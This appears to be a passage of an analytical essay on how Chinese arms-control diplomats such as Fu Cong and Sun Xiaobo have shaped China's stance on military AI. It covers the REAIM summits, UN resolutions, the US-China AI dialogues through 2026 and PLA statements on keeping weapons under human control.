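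Government representatives called the Seoul blueprint "more action-oriented", according to Lee in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*. Ma Shengkun, who led China's delegation, asked countries to assess risks, train personnel and avoid an arms race. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning then listed China's five principles and said that other participants had recognised their value. Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) reported both statements and accused foreign media of hyping China's refusal to endorse the blueprint, but neither official explained the refusal.

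The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024) attributed China's refusal to "strategic reasons". The pledge on nuclear weapons may have been one of them. Another new passage, on keeping terrorist groups from using AI to spread weapons of mass destruction, is much less likely to have been a reason, since China says it wants to prevent that too. India and Israel also attended without endorsing the blueprint.

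Li Chijiang repeated the five principles in A Coruña, according to the official readout translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. He said that China would "advance military intelligentization", the Chinese term for building AI into the armed forces, while staying out of an arms race and keeping its policy transparent. The readout contains no reason for China's decision not to join the declaration.

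Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, wrote that terms such as "responsible use" were too vague, that the declaration could lock in Western countries' lead, and that China was catching up and needed room to develop its own systems. These reasons come from a journalist rather than the delegation, although his newspaper belongs to the city's Communist Party committee. The complaint about vagueness is weak because China's own principles are just as vague and include "responsible". The need for room to develop is a more believable reason.

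Critics conclude that China supports principles but declines commitments. This fits its choices to accept a modest text in 2023 and refuse a more detailed blueprint in 2024. However, the blueprint wasn't legally binding either, so China was avoiding political expectations rather than legal obligations. Its preference for the UN can't fully explain the refusal, because the 2023 summit was also outside the UN.

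The American refusal in 2026 makes it harder to treat this as a uniquely Chinese habit. The United States had already opposed a UN resolution on military AI that resembled one it supported in 2024. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the US delegation feared "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology. China did not vote against the resolution in the First Committee, where only Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia joined the United States in opposing it.

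That resolution led to the three-day meeting in June 2026 at which Shen spoke. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as the first UN gathering devoted to military AI. China got the forum it had asked for, but the meeting was an exchange of views and could not set rules.

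## Where did their careers lead, and how much authority do they have over AI policy?

Fu Cong now holds one of the most senior posts in Chinese diplomacy, and Sun Xiaobo has a second job that covers AI in general. But other parts of the government ran China's AI talks with the United States in May 2024 and September 2026, and the clearest commitments on military AI have come from Xi Jinping. The arms control diplomats probably have a good deal of influence over China's wording on AI and much less over what its armed forces do.

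### Brussels, New York and Vienna

Fu left the Department of Arms Control in December 2022 to become ambassador to the European Union, a post that had been vacant for almost a year. Chik reported that Fu used his welcome message to promote China's market and its "modernisation". Weapons were a small part of the job, because China and the EU then disagreed about market access and human rights.

In 2024 he became China's permanent representative to the UN in New York. He speaks for China in the Security Council, where it has a veto, and did so when the Council discussed AI in December 2024.

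His main achievement on AI was a Chinese resolution on capacity-building, which he introduced and the General Assembly adopted without a vote on 1 July 2024. Capacity-building means helping countries, mostly poorer ones, get the skills, data and computing power they need to use AI. More than 100 countries co-sponsored the resolution, including the United States. Fu told reporters that it complemented an American resolution on safe AI from that March, but he also criticised US restrictions on investment in Chinese technology.

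Countries agreed on the resolution more easily than on weapons because it covers only non-military AI and isn't legally binding. Even so, the Foreign Ministry has since run workshops for foreign officials, which it presents as a way of carrying out the resolution.

Li Song became China's permanent representative to the UN organisations in Vienna in 2023. Wang Qun, the former director-general, had taken the same post in 2018. The most important of these organisations is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear material. Li has used the post to oppose the American and British plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. The agency has no authority over military AI, so he has little occasion in this job to follow up his two papers.

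### Sun Xiaobo's second title

Sun is also the Foreign Ministry's Coordinator for AI Affairs. It isn't clear when the ministry created the title, but it was in use by 20 October 2025. On that day Sun opened a capacity-building workshop in Shanghai for officials from more than 20 countries, according to the ministry's *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai* (2025). He told them that AI "should not become a game of the rich countries and the wealthy". He had addressed the First Committee as director-general the same month.

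Sun coordinates AI policy only for the Foreign Ministry, though his title could suggest that he runs it for the whole government. Other bodies, such as the Cyberspace Administration of China, write and enforce the rules that Chinese AI companies must follow.

The 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai gives some idea of Sun's rank. He answered journalists' questions on 7 July, before the conference opened (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 2026). Xi gave the keynote address. Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin, a more senior diplomat than Sun, spoke at the high-level meeting on 18 July (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting*, 2026).

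### The Xi'an speech

Sun gave a long speech as coordinator at a meeting on AI and human development in Xi'an on 21 August 2026. Amina Mohammed, the UN's deputy secretary-general, was in the audience. In the speech, *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (2026), Sun made four proposals and tied each to something Xi had said in Shanghai the month before.

He first asked countries to encourage open source, in which developers publish software or AI models for others to use and adapt. He also wanted stable supply chains and an end to "resource bottlenecks". This probably refers in part to US controls on advanced chips, although he didn't mention them.

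His second proposal was to keep AI secure and always under human control. His disarmament speeches make human control a requirement for weapons, but here he applied it to AI as a whole, giving the example of models that "are said to have the capability to attack critical infrastructure". He called on countries to work together to prevent misuse and pointed to China's rules on generative AI.

These two proposals partly conflict. Once a developer publishes a model, nobody can take it back, so open source makes it harder to keep a dangerous model away from criminals. Supporters of open source reply that it lets more people find and fix a model's faults. Sun didn't discuss the problem or say whether some models are too dangerous to publish.

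Sun's third proposal, on culture, was that AI should respect every country's sovereignty and cultural diversity and not reflect only one region's civilisation. His examples included a digital reconstruction of the Library Cave at Dunhuang, which once held more than 60,000 relics, and Chinese help for countries that want models in their own languages. The language work has practical value because less common languages have little digital text for training models. The appeal to sovereignty is more ambiguous, because a government could also use it to justify controlling what chatbots tell its citizens.

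Sun called the UN the main channel for governing AI and wanted developing countries to have more say. He warned against letting "a few countries or companies" monopolise AI resources. He listed China's contributions, including the 2024 resolution and a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

The speech was much friendlier than the ones he gives on disarmament. He didn't criticize the United States by name or mention weapons or armed forces. Less than two months later, at the First Committee, he accused Washington of seeking absolute strategic superiority. Much of the difference comes from the audiences. In Xi'an he was addressing UN officials and offering to share the benefits of Chinese AI, whereas First Committee delegates trade accusations about each other's arsenals. Still, some of the underlying complaints are the same. His warning about monopolies is a milder version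 of his October 2025 objection to "discriminatory and exclusive standards".

### Talks with the United States

Sun has led China in direct talks with the United States on arms control. Other officials have taken the lead on AI.

| Date | Talks | Who led for China | Who led for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2023 | Arms control, in Washington | Sun Xiaobo | Mallory Stewart, State Department |
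| 14 May 2024 | AI, in Geneva | Foreign Ministry's North American and Oceanian department | National Security Council and State Department |
| September 2026 | AI, within trade talks in the United States | Vice Premier He Lifeng led the trade talks | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the trade talks |
| November 2026 (planned) | AI | Unclear | Unclear |

The November 2023 meeting was the first round of arms control talks between the United States and China in several years. Stewart, then an assistant secretary of state, described it in an interview with Kimball and Giacomo (2024), *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*. She had brought officials from several US agencies because she wanted "the best expertise" in the room, and said China had done the same only "to a certain degree". The United States suggested measures such as giving notice of missile tests. China made no proposals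 and left many American questions unanswered. Stewart's account is about nuclear weapons and doesn't mention AI.

Sun may have lacked the authority or the information to answer, since questions about China's nuclear build-up concern forces that his ministry doesn't command. But China also keeps its arsenal secret on purpose, as Fu had openly argued in 2020, so a better-informed delegation might have given the same non-answers. Stewart's account also gives only one side.

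In February 2024, Sun proposed that the nuclear powers agree not to use nuclear weapons first. China has made that promise itself since 1964, so he needed little authority of his own to propose it. In July 2024, China suspended arms control talks with the United States in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. This closed Sun's main channel to Washington because of a dispute that his department doesn't handle.

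The Foreign Ministry department that manages relations with the United States led China's side of the May 2024 talks on AI. The science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the internet regulator supported it, according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an article in the newsletter Geopolitechs. The article's list of participating agencies includes neither the Department of Arms Control nor the military, though it may be incomplete. Geopolitechs argues that China treated the talks mostly as a way to steady the relationship, while the American side concentrated on safety and misuse. China also used the talks to object to US chip controls. The two governments produced no joint statement or shared project.

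They agreed later in 2024 to hold a second round, but official talks on AI did not resume until September 2026. Xi and President Donald Trump decided to start an official dialogue on AI during Trump's visit to China in May 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that in July China was still working out which ministries should send officials, and that it wanted technical discussions rather than political ones.

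The first session was part of the trade talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's lead negotiator in those talks, met Bessent in New York on 20 September to discuss trade and AI, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Four days later, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson announced that the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

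China has good reasons to put AI there. The trade officials can bargain over chips, which China badly wants, and they have a regular channel that both presidents support. But they know far less than arms control officials about weapons, verification or how a false alarm can start a war.

Xi and Trump then agreed during Xi's state visit to Washington that September to hold another round in November. They also promised a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House calls the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Foreign Ministry still speaks publicly about the dialogue. Its spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that China wanted to continue it but that the UN should remain the main channel for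 governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

It is unclear who was to lead China's side in the November talks. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the two governments had still not announced a date by 17 November and had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would count as an incident. Sun's second title makes him an obvious candidate for some role, but given the September session, it is just as likely that an economic official led and the Foreign Ministry sent support.

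### Do they speak for the military?

In May 2022, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued that China's military does not want to talk about AI. Allen, who had previously worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, reported that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had turned down American requests to discuss the risks of military AI. Chinese diplomats were willing to discuss the subject, but they would not be buying, testing or using the systems. If Allen is right, other governments can negotiate with the Foreign Ministry for years without learning how the PLA keeps its AI under control.

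The Defence Ministry has since adopted the diplomats' language. On 11 March 2026 its spokesperson Jiang Bin said that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control", according to China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He objected to "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death". He also opposed using AI to seek absolute military dominance or undermine other countries' sovereignty and territorial security, which is almost exactly what Li Song told the CCW in 2021.

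This makes it unlikely that the diplomats invented a position the military rejects, but it doesn't show which ministry writes the text. The Foreign Ministry may have persuaded the PLA to accept its principles, or it may have been reading out principles vague enough for the PLA to approve without persuasion.

Jiang's statement also does little to refute Allen's complaint that the PLA avoids discussions in which the other side can ask questions. Jiang was answering a question about reports that the US military wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI and had used AI tools in operations against Venezuela and Iran. His reported remarks criticize the United States and give no details about the PLA's own systems.

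Unofficial meetings provide somewhat better evidence against him. Scholars from the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's main research institute, attended a seminar on military AI at Tsinghua University in Beijing on 1 July 2026, according to CISS (2026), the university's security studies centre. The UN's disarmament research institute also took part. The agenda included measures to build confidence between armed forces, legal reviews of new weapons and the meaning of human control, all of which a serious official negotiation would have to cover.

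CISS also takes part in an unofficial dialogue with American experts. CISS says more than 30 people, including the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl, attended the thirteenth round in Dubai in November 2025 and discussed how to sort AI uses by risk. Such meetings let experts test ideas that officials can't yet raise, but the participants can't commit their governments, and a scholar at a military academy is far removed from the officers who plan operations.

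Retired officers can also speak more freely than diplomats. Zhou Bo, a former PLA senior colonel now at CISS, said at another Tsinghua event that summer that China and the United States should lead in making the rules instead of waiting for Europe (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). This fits poorly with the Foreign Ministry's demand that all countries write the rules together through the UN. At the same event, Robin Geiss, who heads the UN institute, called a global convention on military AI unrealistic for now. He wanted Washington and Beijing to consider a moratorium on crossing technical thresholds that scientists would define. Such a deal would depend far more on the two militaries than on the First Committee.

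Official military contacts may be growing. At their September summit, Xi and Trump agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The agreement is separate from the AI incident channel, but it could give officers a way to explain, for example, that a drone had malfunctioned and was not attacking.

The two presidents went further when they met in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is wider than the Xi–Biden understanding of 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it may be weaker, because "involved" could mean little more than approving a plan that software has written, and Bessent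 didn't explain what counts as a major operation. This is also an American account of the agreement, and China may describe it differently.

Unlike Sun, Xi can give the PLA orders, because he chairs the Central Military Commission. A government that wants a binding commitment from China's armed forces will need Xi's approval, whatever the diplomats agree to. Talks on practical questions, such as how the PLA tests its targeting software or whom it would call after an accident, would also require PLA officers.
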